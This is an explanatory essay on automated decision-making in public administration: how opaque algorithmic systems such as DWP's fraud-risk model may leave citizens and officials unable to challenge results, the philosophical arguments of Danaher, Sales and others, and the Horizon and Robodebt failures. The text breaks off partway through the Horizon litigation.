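# Human subordination to automated administration and the gap in understanding between citizens and AI systems

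## What automated administration is and who fails to understand it

Automated administration is the use of computer systems to make, or largely determine, public authorities' decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit, how many hours of home care they receive, whether they owe the state money, or which premises an inspector visits. Computers have done some of this work for decades, but the programs have become more varied. Besides software that calculates entitlements from fixed rules, authorities now use models that estimate from past cases who is likely to be committing fraud, and chatbots that answer questions about the law. In March 2025, a British minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, had deployed 58 automations, which had handled 44.46 million claims, according to Counsel, the magazine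 of the bar of England and Wales.

People who depend on an automated administrative system often cannot tell how it reached a result. The cognitive gap is the distance between how the system produces a result and what those people can understand and check. Critics argue that this gap leaves both citizens and the officials who apply public rules to cases (caseworkers, assessors, inspectors) subordinate to the system, because nobody can question a result they cannot follow. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on which person and which part of the process they are describing.

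### One claim, from form to letter

Suppose a woman loses her job and claims Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. She asks for an advance to cover her bills until the first payment.

As soon as she submits her details, data-matching software can compare what DWP holds about her with other agencies' records and highlight discrepancies. If another agency has recorded someone else's earnings under her name, the mistake enters her claim at this stage, before any official has read it.

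Her request for an advance then goes to a program that determines whether anyone should check it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a model that estimates the probability of fraud and refers high-risk requests to an official, who reviews the information and approves or declines. DWP mixes these requests with a control group, and the official never sees the scores or knows which cases the model picked. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. This figure is more believable because officials cannot be stricter with flagged cases if they don't know which ones they are. DWP states that a human makes every payment decision, but it also reports that the median wait for flagged requests is one day longer than for requests "approved automatically", so a human evidently does not look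 at every request.

In other systems, officials see the score in the file when they decide a case. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes a tool that the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, has used to give visa applications risk ratings, which had a significant effect on the outcome. An official who sees a rating on opening a file starts with an impression of the application that they would not otherwise have.

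If the claim succeeds, a program calculates the monthly payment, partly from the wages that reached the claimant in that month. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make such decisions, though Counsel notes that the Act presumes a human is responsible for the computer. Finally, software can fill in a template for the decision letter, or a language model can draft the explanation. The letter is the only stage the claimant sees. If it contains a refusal without a proper reason, she cannot tell whether the cause was a data match, a score, a wrongly coded rule or an official's judgement.

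### Three kinds of program

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) gives the example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills, where the program uses "if A, then B" logic to pay the grant if the applicant has reached a certain age. A programmer can read such a rule, and so can a lawyer with a little help. But *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that a benefit system can have thousands of intersecting rules, more than anyone can hold in mind. It adds that even a clear rule can have unforeseen effects when applied to real records. In its hypothetical example, a rule that refuses benefit to anyone with more than six months' continuous unemployment on file may shut out women who took maternity leave.

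A learned model gets its rules from data, through machine learning. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a logistic regression model trained on past child welfare records. Logistic regression multiplies each recorded fact by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Training finds the weights that best fit the past cases. An auditor can read these weights to see which facts raise a score. A deep neural network has so many interacting numbers that even a specialist learns little from inspecting them. The specialist has to test the model from outside, by changing a case and watching the result, or build a simpler approximation of it.

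Knowing that a system is a learned model is not enough to determine whether an expert can interpret it. DWP discloses that its advances model is a "supervised binary classifier", which means it learned from past cases with known outcomes to sort new ones into two groups. But DWP withholds the architecture, and the description applies equally to a short list of weights and a neural network.

A language model is a learned model that produces text, including reasons for a decision. New York City built its MyCity chatbot on outside companies' models to guide business owners through local rules, and the chatbot wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Even experts cannot read such a model as they would read a rule, and the authority that uses it has often not seen the training data. The model will generate an explanation when asked, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn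 that this explanation need not reflect the real basis of the output.

### Secrecy, training and complexity

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell traced this opacity to deliberate secrecy, lack of technical training, and complexity beyond human grasp.

Secrecy about how a system works shuts out the citizen first, and the court too unless a judge obtains disclosure. It can also shut out the official, as DWP's arrangement does on purpose, and even the authority, if it bought the system under a contract with confidentiality terms, but the maker always knows. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine the usual defences of secrecy and find them weaker than they sound. One defence is that people will game a system they understand. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this is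 a serious danger only if the system relies on loose proxies for what it ought to measure, and people can change the relevant facts with little effort or expense, improving their result without becoming any more eligible. Nobody can game the choice of training data or the type of model, because the designer makes those choices. On this reasoning, DWP has a case for hiding which details of a claim cause it to be flagged, since fraudsters might adapt. It has a much weaker case for withholding the model's architecture and the quantity of data behind it, which it also does.

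The other common defence is trade secrecy. This argument makes sense for a firm that has to recover its investment on the market, but it is weak where a public authority paid for a custom design or built the tool itself. Yet Cofone and Strandburg find that some public bodies claim trade secrecy even for systems developed in-house.

Most citizens, officials and judges lack the training to understand the code, even when they can see it. The system's maker has that training, and an authority can employ engineers who do. A court can hear experts, but Sales notes that judicial review in England normally relies on written evidence with little expert testimony, and that changing this will take time and money. A claimant disputing a few hundred pounds is unlikely to have either. An engineer who can read every line of the code, meanwhile, may not know the benefit regulations well enough to notice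 that the code departs from them.

A system can be too complex for anyone to understand, including its maker. According to Sales, even experienced designers and engineers may find some systems impossible to evaluate, let alone judges. Cofone and Strandburg think that people often overstate this problem, because the maker of even a very inscrutable model can disclose what data it learned from, what objective the designers chose, and how often and about whom it errs. Such facts would help a court or a parliament decide whether an authority should use the system at all. They help an individual claimant less, because she can't tell from an error rate whether her own case is one of the errors.

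### Review, and why it needs reasons

Review, the re-examination of a decision, can happen in Britain through internal review by the authority, appeal to a tribunal, complaint to an ombudsman or judicial review (Alshehri, 2025, *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*). A benefits tribunal can replace the authority's decision with its own, while an ombudsman investigates bad administration and mostly recommends remedies. On judicial review, a court typically asks whether the authority followed a fair procedure, kept within its legal powers and made a decision that a reasonable authority could make, without judging whether the decision was right. The Law Commission, which proposes law reform in England and Wales, has called judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among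 new Law Commission projects*.

None of this is much use unless a claimant knows about the decision. She also needs the reasons for it, and the evidence to answer them, before the deadline for a challenge passes. The reviewer must be able to change the result or order a new decision.

A claimant may never learn that the advances model selected her request for checking. DWP offers no separate way to contest the selection, so she can appeal only against the payment decision that follows. This matters if the selection is uneven, and Counsel reports that DWP's own fairness analyses show statistically significant disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status. DWP considers concerns about unfair treatment minimal, but an appeal over one claimant's payment is a poor way to test that assessment.

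British data protection law offers some help. Since February 2026, organisations that automate significant decisions must tell people about them, let them make representations and challenge the result, and provide human intervention on request, according to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026). But these safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and an authority and a claimant may well disagree about whether there was any.

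The duty to give reasons is a public authority's legal duty to tell a person why it decided as it did. Sales explains that English law has no general duty to give reasons, but that statutes can impose one and courts will imply one where fairness requires it. Benefit claimants have a right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal.

Other rights depend on this one. If DWP refuses a claim because its records show savings above the limit, the claimant can produce a bank statement. But if it refuses because a model rated her as high risk, she has nothing to disprove. Without the reasons, a court can also hardly tell whether the authority considered the right matters or used its power for a proper purpose. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) claims more broadly that people who cannot get the reasons for a decision, or a credible substitute for them, cannot come to see the authority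 behind it as rightful.

Courts are wary when officials work out their reasons for a decision after making it, since even an honest official may shape the explanation to fit the challenge. Sales thinks the law should in principle be more receptive to later reasons for automated decisions, because the system often cannot give reasons at the time. But he wants careful scrutiny of those reasons, especially if the accountable official cannot explain the result either. He also counts a good audit trail among the possible benefits of automation. This seems fair for rule-based systems, since a well-built one can log every rule it applied to a case, a fuller record than most officials could give of their own thinking.

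### Subordination in law and in practice

People are subordinated to a system when they must act on or accept its results without real power to question or change them. This idea partly overlaps with "algocracy", a term the philosopher John Danaher adopted from the sociologist A. Aneesh and uses for governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. Subordination has a legal form and a practical one.

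In the legal form, the rules require the official to enter whatever figure the program produces, and the claimant has no appeal that could alter it. An official should be subordinate to Parliament and pay no more than the regulations allow. But here she must pay the program's figure even when the program misapplies the regulations, which makes her subordinate to the program.

According to Sales, it is established in English law that an official to whom Parliament has given discretion must consider each case on its merits and be ready to depart from policy. An official who rubber-stamps somebody else's conclusion acts unlawfully. Sales suggests that an official may lawfully use an automated system if she exercises meaningful oversight, considers all the relevant data and has the "authority and competence to change the decision". The law can give her the authority but not the competence, and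 without the competence she is in practice subordinate to the system.

In the practical form, the power exists but nobody can use it. An official may have the power to override the system's result but get no reasons from the system to weigh against the claimant's account, or have only ten minutes for each file, or have a manager who wants every override justified in writing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's result despite evidence that should have led one to reject it, also makes officials less likely to override. A claimant, too, can be unable to use her right of appeal if she has no idea what to appeal against.

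Opacity makes the practical form more likely, but a person can face either without the other. A claimant may fully understand a published formula and still be unable to change its result. The DWP official who checks advances knows almost nothing about the model, but she has no score to defer to and can approve or decline on the evidence. She has no power over which requests are selected, however, and cannot ask why one was sent to her when another went through automatically.

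## The argument that reliance on opaque systems subordinates people

In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that institutions had come to depend on programs nobody understood any more. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, gives the example of a programmer who cares only about writing code and almost never documents it. His computer centre comes to rely on programs "whose structure only he, if anyone, understands", and keeps him on much as a bank might keep an idle employee because only he knows the combination to the safe.

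Weizenbaum warned in his book that adopting computers may be an "irreversible commitment", because organisations can come to find them indispensable (quoted in *Eliza's world*, a later appreciation of him). He had already described the effect on responsibility in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). With no human answerable for "what the machine says", he wrote, people have no theory to agree or disagree with, and so no basis for challenging the result.

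Rosenberg's *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, made the claim more exact by arguing that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and what they need to know. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but not to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg also noted that anyone who relies on a system she cannot follow must either redo the computer's work or accept its output uncritically. In a benefits office, a caseworker would have to recalculate the payment by hand, if she had the time and knew the regulations, or send out the program's figure.

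Weizenbaum did not think that computers alone had created this condition. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that they "merely reinforced and amplified" pressures already at work in a technological society. Critics can therefore reply that large organisations cause the problem, and that it would persist even if every computer were removed.

### Rule by the knowledgeable and rule by algorithm

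It is not obvious why people should mind being governed by methods they can't follow if the results are good. Much of the criticism of automated decisions doesn't address this question. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that critics mostly invoke legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. Legitimacy here is what public decision-making must have to exercise authority over people rightfully.

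An exception is Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), who modelled his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some outcomes are better than others regardless of how anyone reaches them, and we should judge public decision-making by whether it reaches the better ones.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
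3. If such people exist, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when they have sole or predominant authority.
4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when an elite of the knowledgeable holds power.

Estlund presents this conclusion as a threat to anyone who judges government by its results alone. To avoid it, he adds the condition that a procedure must be justifiable to the people under it for reasons they can understand. A knowledgeable elite may decide well and still fail this condition, because its members cannot put what they know into words or because the public cannot follow them.

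Estlund had in mind a stable class of generally wiser people. Danaher follows the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen in pointing out that a group might know better only on certain questions, only for a time, or only when its members act together. The argument depends only on a society deferring to someone because they seem more likely to be right, and a society can defer to a computer system for the same reason. A tax office does this when it lets a model choose whom to audit because the model finds more evasion than its inspectors do.

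Danaher's own argument is shorter:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He separates the opacity concern from the more familiar complaint that authorities collect and use people's data covertly and without their consent, which he calls the hiddenness concern. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive on grounds of this kind, because it made telecoms companies store customers' data for up to two years. The opacity concern is about whether people can follow the reasoning the system applies to the data. A claimant could consent to every use of her records and still not know why she lost her benefit. Secret source code falls under opacity on this scheme, despite the name "hiddenness",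 because it keeps people from learning the basis of a decision.

Danaher compares three views to explain why opacity damages legitimacy. Some philosophers judge a procedure only by its results, and might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts. Others judge only the procedure itself, and might have to approve of a respectful process that plainly leads to a bad decision. Danaher thinks both matter. On this mixed view, an opaque system that decides well still has a procedural defect, which good results may outweigh but do not remove. This position is fairly modest, which explains why he writes of a "threat". Someone who cares only about results can reject his first premise, and then needs to answer only the example of the mistreated witness.

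The change can happen without anyone choosing it. Danaher's illustration is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so that unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know why the company does this, and it wastes less space. But they can't find anything without directions from the system. Danaher fears that public decision-making will go the same way, starting with systems that are easy to follow and ending with ones that are not. (The later gradual disempowerment argument, that people may lose influence little by little as institutions come to need them less, has a similar shape.)

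Danaher considers a tax model that the public knows only as a tool for finding likely evaders, and argues that people need to understand more than this. Because the state is exercising coercive power over people it should treat as equals, they must be able to scrutinise the factors that produce the model's results, though they don't need an extremely fine-grained understanding. Many real disputes fall in the large area between knowing a model's purpose and understanding it in such detail. A published list of factors and weights might satisfy Danaher, but he does not say whether a list of factors without the weights would.

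The premise that algorithmic systems limit understanding is empirical, and it is truer of some systems than of others. Danaher blames secrecy, the complexity of learned models, and the way programmers build new programs on top of old ones, which makes the output depend on a collection of code that no individual has time to take apart. An old benefits system can have the last problem without using machine learning, while a short regression formula that the authority has published has none of the three.

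### Resisting or living with opaque systems

One response is to refuse such systems. The technology writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to politicise the problem and even to sabotage the system. Danaher doubts that this could work across all of government, since the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it, but his main doubt is moral. Revenue agencies are short of staff, and their inspectors may miss connections between financial records that a program would find. Tax evasion deprives public services of money. Officials are also prone to unconscious biases, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automation can protect minorities by limiting official discretion. Danaher does not endorse Zarsky's argument, because designers can build their own biases into a program. But he accepts that a carefully designed system might be fairer as well as more effective, in which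 case dismantling it would harm the people resistance is meant to protect.

The other response is to keep the systems but also keep people involved, most obviously through human review. A 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who write on technology and law, proposed that people should get notice when a predictive system targets them, a chance to examine the evidence and the logic applied to it, and an appeal to an impartial adjudicator. Danaher doubts this is enough, because some systems are too complex for any reviewer to follow. If a legislature permits only systems that experts can follow, citizens and courts will depend on those experts, and rule by algorithm will become rule by the knowledgeable again.

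This last step seems to need more argument. Courts already depend on engineers and doctors to explain things that judges cannot work out, and a litigant who can call her own expert is not ruled by experts just because she relies on them. Danaher answers that our present deference to specialists is a compromise, not something to cherish, and that the gap between those who control large datasets and those who don't may make it worse. That may be so, but this answer concerns who can afford an expert, a problem that a government could address.

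Danaher's other proposals would strengthen citizens directly. Drugs or implants might improve their reasoning, but he thinks modest improvements would be useless against systems far beyond human capacities, and radical ones are speculative. Citizens might record their dealings with officials, but recordings alone do not explain a model. Everyone might instead have a personal AI assistant to interpret the systems that affect them, an idea close to the present-day claim that AI can make government easier to understand. Danaher objects that other people would design the assistant, that institutions would still hold most of the data, and that users might simply defer to it. He bases the last objection on chess teams that paired a person with a computer. The best teams did not have the strongest human players, because those players were too inclined to second-guess the machine.

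Danaher suggests that some mixture of legal review and enhancement offers the best chance, but he is pessimistic even about that. Much of his pessimism comes from requiring each citizen to consciously understand the basis for decisions. Human review would look considerably better if it were enough for an independent person acting for the citizen to be able to understand the system and get a wrong result changed.

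### Rigid code and rights that people cannot use

Sales (2019), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, raised a similar worry from the practice of law. He compares a legal rule to a step-by-step procedure in which certain facts lead to a certain response. People who apply legal rules, however, can adjust them slightly for cases the legislator did not foresee. Aristotle called this equity, and thought that law needed it to stay true to its purpose. Sales illustrates the difference with the card game patience, in which a player can try a forbidden move with real cards but not on a computer.

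Sales argues that when an authority turns a rule into code, it risks freezing the power relations that the rule contains. People may come to see these relations as natural and stop asking whether they could be different. The problem is worse because lawyers and the public know too little about code to appreciate how easily it can be wrong or rewritten. Secrecy also makes it worse, particularly when governments hire technology companies to deliver public services. *The Automated State* (2024), an American law review article, describes a similar warning from critics in the United States about a "secret state" in which proprietary systems cannot provide basic reasons for actions that impair people's rights.

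Sales says that people dealing with the system can feel they face a fixed and remorseless power that takes no account of extenuating circumstances. He warns that they risk moving "from citizen to consumer and then on to serf", but adds that digital services can also give people much better access to education, medical help and legal advice. Individual rights are the traditional protection against domination. Sales thinks they will remain valuable but will not be enough if citizens know so much less than the authority that they "are in practice unable to deploy their rights effectively".

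Rigidity and opacity are different faults, although Sales treats them together. A program with ten published rules may be clear and still refuse a claimant whose circumstances the rules don't cover. Sales expected that more advanced AI might one day recognise hard cases and pass them to a human, or even apply equity itself, since he regards applying equity as partly a matter of recognising patterns. His complaint about frozen rules therefore applies most strongly to rule-based systems, while Danaher's argument applies most strongly to learned models. Replacing either type of system with the other could reduce one fault but worsen the other.

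Sales is less pessimistic than Danaher about remedies. He proposes a public commission of programmers, lawyers and ethicists that could inspect confidential code, advise courts and Parliament, and publish as much as possible. Dissatisfied claimants might also be able to ask for a slower, more detailed assessment, and courts could group cases about the same fault in a system. He admits that the commission would be one expert elite monitoring another and that this is to some degree unavoidable, though openness about its procedures and reports could reduce the danger. He also warns that the commission would not be cheap.

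### Reasons and respect for the person

Sales asks whether people can use their rights. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), argue that withholding reasons wrongs people even if the decision would have gone against them anyway. Their concern is with "inscrutable" algorithms, whose predictions nobody can independently verify when they receive them. A prediction that a particular person will reoffend is inscrutable in this sense, but a facial recognition match is not, because an official can look at the photograph.

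Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that a public authority that gives a person reasons treats her as someone who can understand and judge what it does to her. They quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, for whom a person under unreasoned authority is "a mere object of the law". In their view, an authority does not give such reasons by explaining how it designed a model and what data it used, which is roughly the disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an official who refuses a request for benefits and, when asked why, explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and what care she takes to avoid bias. Her answer may be true and useful, but she has not explained why she refused this request.

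If a statute tells an official to assess how dangerous a defendant is before granting bail, she must show how she assessed this defendant, and a score she cannot explain does not help her do that. If the statute expressly allows the algorithm, her legal position is easier to defend, because relying on the score is part of what the legislature told her to do. Sarid and Ben-Zvi therefore prefer express authorisation, but note that few laws provide it. Even with authorisation, the defendant would still not be given a reason for the decision.

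Their larger fear is the cumulative effect of many such decisions. The sociologist Max Weber described the modern world as disenchanted, meaning that people believe they could find out how the things around them work, even if they never try. Few claimants have read the regulations that determine their benefits, but they can assume that somebody could explain them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that inscrutable algorithms could undermine this assumption. As more people lose a benefit or a visa on grounds that nobody can explain, and more people hear about it from relatives and friends, humans would be able to explain less of public life. They call this "re-enchantment", an odd kind that comes from taking calculation further than humans can follow.

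They present it as a danger but do not say at what point it would set in. They cite a study of 250 uses of algorithms by public bodies across the European Union. A considerable proportion of the algorithms were inscrutable, and in many other cases it was unclear what type of algorithm the body used. They treat an undisclosed program as effectively inscrutable, and a claimant may not notice the difference. The difference affects the argument, though, because a court or a legislature can end secrecy. A state that uses many undisclosed programs has therefore not put its decisions permanently beyond human explanation.

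### Whether officials are any easier to understand

In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), Coglianese and Lai object that critics compare algorithms with an ideal official who does not exist. Officials tire, forget, and favour evidence for what they already believe. Judges' sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race, and decisions on American disability benefits differ markedly between officials. Groups can do worse, because members suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, as happened before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986. Officials also do not understand their own minds. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai describe human decision-making as a set of algorithms "of arguably greater complexity" than the digital ones. American courts do not require officials to give complete explanations, and Coglianese and Lai expect that an agency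 could usually satisfy the courts by explaining in general terms how its algorithm works and what data it uses.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi have a good reply to the comparison with the brain. The law is concerned with the consideration that an official believed justified her decision, which we can learn without examining her neurons. They give the example of a lactose-intolerant woman who refuses a cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk. Because we know her reason, we can correct her mistake. A claimant can likewise correct an official who is mistaken about the claimant's savings. In 2019, when the US Supreme Court reviewed a government decision to add a citizenship question to the census, it asked what the official's genuine reasons were without inquiring into the state of his brain.

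The reply works less well against bureaucracies. Sarid and Ben-Zvi concede that officials sometimes give false reasons, but point out that courts can investigate bad faith. An agency may also send everyone the same standard paragraph, or have nobody left who remembers why it adopted a practice. If claimants weren't getting usable answers before automation, they have lost little to the program, and the critics' complaint is really about bureaucracy.

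A prejudiced caseworker harms the people in her caseload, while a mistake in a shared program can affect everyone the program applies to. Coglianese and Lai answer that correcting one program may be easier than retraining many officials. This is true once somebody has found the mistake, but finding it may take a long time if officials can't see how the program works and claimants can't say what is wrong with its results.

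### Whether opacity itself does the harm

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public and of the public's rights. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. So the standards philosophers devised for human government apply less strongly to them, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs other grounds.

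One secret benefit formula might pay every claimant what the law provides, while another underpays some claimants, who cannot appeal because they don't know how the authority calculated their payments. Danaher would object to both formulas. On Volkov's account, the second is plainly wrong because it deprives people of money and a hearing, but it is much less clear what is wrong with the first.

In automated administration as it exists, however, a ministry or council rules, not a program, and it keeps its legal duties when it buys software. If it owes a claimant a written explanation, it still owes her one whatever the software can produce. So Volkov's doubts about holding algorithms to human standards do not help the authority. His account of opacity is also useful to the critics, because it implies that they should identify the duty the authority broke and show that opacity led to the breach.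 The first secret formula is open to objection too, because the people paid under it cannot know that they are getting the right amount, and if it started to underpay them next year, they might not find out.

These doubts may become more pressing as authorities hand more work to AI systems. Timcke (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy particularly with agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence. The less any human does in a case, the harder it is to say which person failed in a duty, though the authority itself can still be liable.

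### Whether better decisions would make up for it

Citizens may be better off with a correct decision than with one they understand. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that algorithms generally forecast better than people, although many people still prefer a human. Coglianese and Lai cite research on bail, which found that an algorithm could allow up to 42 per cent fewer people to be jailed with no increase in crime. For someone who would otherwise await trial in a cell, avoiding jail matters far more than a clear account of how the judge decided. Other research suggests that machine learning could help environmental regulators find as many as 600 per cent more violators of water pollution rules by improving their choice of which facilities to inspect.

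These figures are estimates of what algorithms could achieve, and they come from tasks with a measurable result, such as whether an inspector finds a violation. Coglianese and Lai themselves say that machine learning needs a mathematically precise goal, enough relevant data, and a population that resembles the one in the data. An accurate answer is harder to define when an official has to decide how much help a disabled person reasonably needs. A program may predict very well what past officials would have awarded, but that does not establish what the law entitles the person to.

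Accuracy also depends on how many mistakes are corrected after the first decision. Suppose officials decide 100,000 claims and get 5 per cent wrong, but give reasons clear enough for appeals to correct 60 per cent of the mistakes. That leaves 2,000 people with a wrong result. A program that got only 3 per cent wrong would leave 2,700 if its results were so obscure that appeals corrected only 10 per cent of the mistakes. If the program got only 1 per cent wrong, it would leave 900, and most claimants would be right to prefer it. These figures are invented, but they show that the two systems can't be properly compared if an authority reports only its initial error rate and not the share of mistakes corrected on appeal.

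An interpretable model can sometimes be as accurate as an opaque one. Sarid and Ben-Zvi give the example of COMPAS, a tool used in the United States to predict reoffending, which researchers matched in accuracy with interpretable models. They also report that specialists disagree about how often this is possible. Where it isn't, they accept that efficiency and accuracy may well be worth losing the reasons for a decision. That loss seems easier to accept when a model only selects which factory an inspector visits than when it determines whether someone gets care, because the inspector will still examine the factory herself.

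### What would support or weaken the argument

The argument rests on a causal claim that people lose the power to question a result because they cannot understand how the system reached it. A case in which officials or claimants tried and failed to correct a suspected mistake, then succeeded once someone explained or disclosed how the system worked, would support this claim. It would be stronger evidence if officials who received an explanation overrode wrong results more often than colleagues who did not, while still accepting correct ones.

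Some findings would point to a cause other than opacity. If an assessor knows why a figure is wrong but has no authority to change it, or a claimant knows but has no tribunal to take it to, their subordination comes from a lack of legal power, and a better explanation would not help. If short, readable programs subordinate people as much as complex learned models do, complexity cannot be the main cause. It would then be worth finding out whether the authority had let any outsiders read the programs.

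Officials might also correct a system without understanding it, by relying on what they can see of the person in front of them. If they did this regularly and their managers accepted it, the argument would be considerably weaker. The same would be true if the office had been just as hard to question before it bought the software, or if wrong results were rare and the authority quickly corrected them. An appeal process that hardly anyone manages to use would strengthen the argument, particularly if claimants had dropped their cases because they could not find out what they had to disprove.

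## Horizon and Robodebt: simple programs that were believed over people

Two of the best-known failures of automated administration involved simple programs rather than AI. Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, added up sales and cash. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, averaged people's yearly income over 26 fortnights. British courts convicted hundreds of people based on Horizon's figures, and the Australian government pursued more than 400,000 people for debts it had no legal basis to claim. Engineers could trace Horizon's faults one by one, and anyone with a calculator could check Robodebt. Yet people spent years unable to get the results changed, so something other than complexity must have prevented it.

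### What subpostmasters could see

The British state owns the Post Office, but self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches, often alongside a shop. Their contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, which the computer company Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Branch staff entered every sale, bill payment and pension payment at a terminal, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If there was less than Horizon had calculated, the Post Office expected her to pay the shortfall.

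A shortfall could mean that somebody had stolen money or given the wrong change, but it could also come from a software fault. In 2015 a clerk at Dalmellington in Scotland entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so the clerk kept pressing Enter, and each press recorded another £8,000. After four presses the accounts showed £32,000, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. An earlier fault sometimes stopped terminals within a branch from sharing data. Staff who could not see a cash transfer entered it again, and Horizon counted it twice.

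The Post Office corrected most duplicated deliveries when it compared branch accounts with its record of the cash it had sent. But a subpostmaster had little chance of finding an error that the Post Office missed. She could print her recent transactions and count her till, but she could not see Fujitsu's central data, its log of known errors, or the changes its staff could make to her accounts remotely. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told Parliament that Fujitsu had an office for altering their balances as well as for repairing the program, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions*. For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely.

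The software also gave her no way to dispute the shortfall. Before the branch could begin a new accounting period, she had to pay it or accept it as a debt to settle later. She could call a helpline, but its staff told many callers that nobody else was having such trouble. Some subpostmasters committed the crime of false accounting by entering cash figures they knew to be wrong so that they could open the next morning.

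Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office eventually charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge when she admitted false accounting and agreed to repay the money, but it would not accept any plea that blamed the computer.

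The Post Office used Horizon's totals to decide who owed money, whom to dismiss and whom to prosecute, often with no other evidence that any money was missing. Subpostmasters knew that they had not taken any money, but they had no explanation of where the totals had come from, and the people who could have given one worked for Fujitsu.

### The presumption that computers work

In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case, but English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

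An earlier, stricter rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, kept a computer's output out of court until the prosecution showed that the machine had been operating properly and that nobody had misused it. In 1997 the Law Commission, with the Post Office's support, recommended repealing section 69. The repeal took effect in 2000, the year prosecutions based on Horizon began. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports the barrister Paul Marshall's argument that the Commission wrongly believed that operators can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them by entering something wrong. The clerk at Dalmellington pressed the key too often, but only because the screen didn't show that the first press had worked.

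At trial the Post Office could produce a printout of the shortfall and rely on the presumption. The defendant then had to produce some evidence of a fault, which, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, is "unlikely to be available without access to the computer system". Prosecutors must disclose material that might help the defence, but the Post Office was both private prosecutor and alleged victim, so its own staff and lawyers decided what to look for and what to hand over. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, asked repeatedly for records of Horizon's faults before her trial in 2010 and did not get what she needed. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

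It is debatable how much of this the presumption caused. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, Britain's Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit, because Section 69 had been a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 1992 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, although she had no technical knowledge of them. The Post Office could probably have met the old test with a statement from a Fujitsu employee, and it did call Fujitsu witnesses in some contested cases.

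But the presumption made it easier to withhold evidence, because prosecutors who can rely on it need not ask a system's maker about faults, and may be better off not knowing about them. If they had to prove that the system worked, they would at least have to ask, and the defence could question the answer. The Ministry accepts that defendants might be better able to test computer evidence against them without the presumption.

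### How the courts changed their minds

The subpostmasters won when they could finally examine the system. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster from north Wales, led a group of 555 people who sued the Post Office in the High Court. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that their contracts required the Post Office to act in good faith and to investigate a shortfall fairly before demanding the money.

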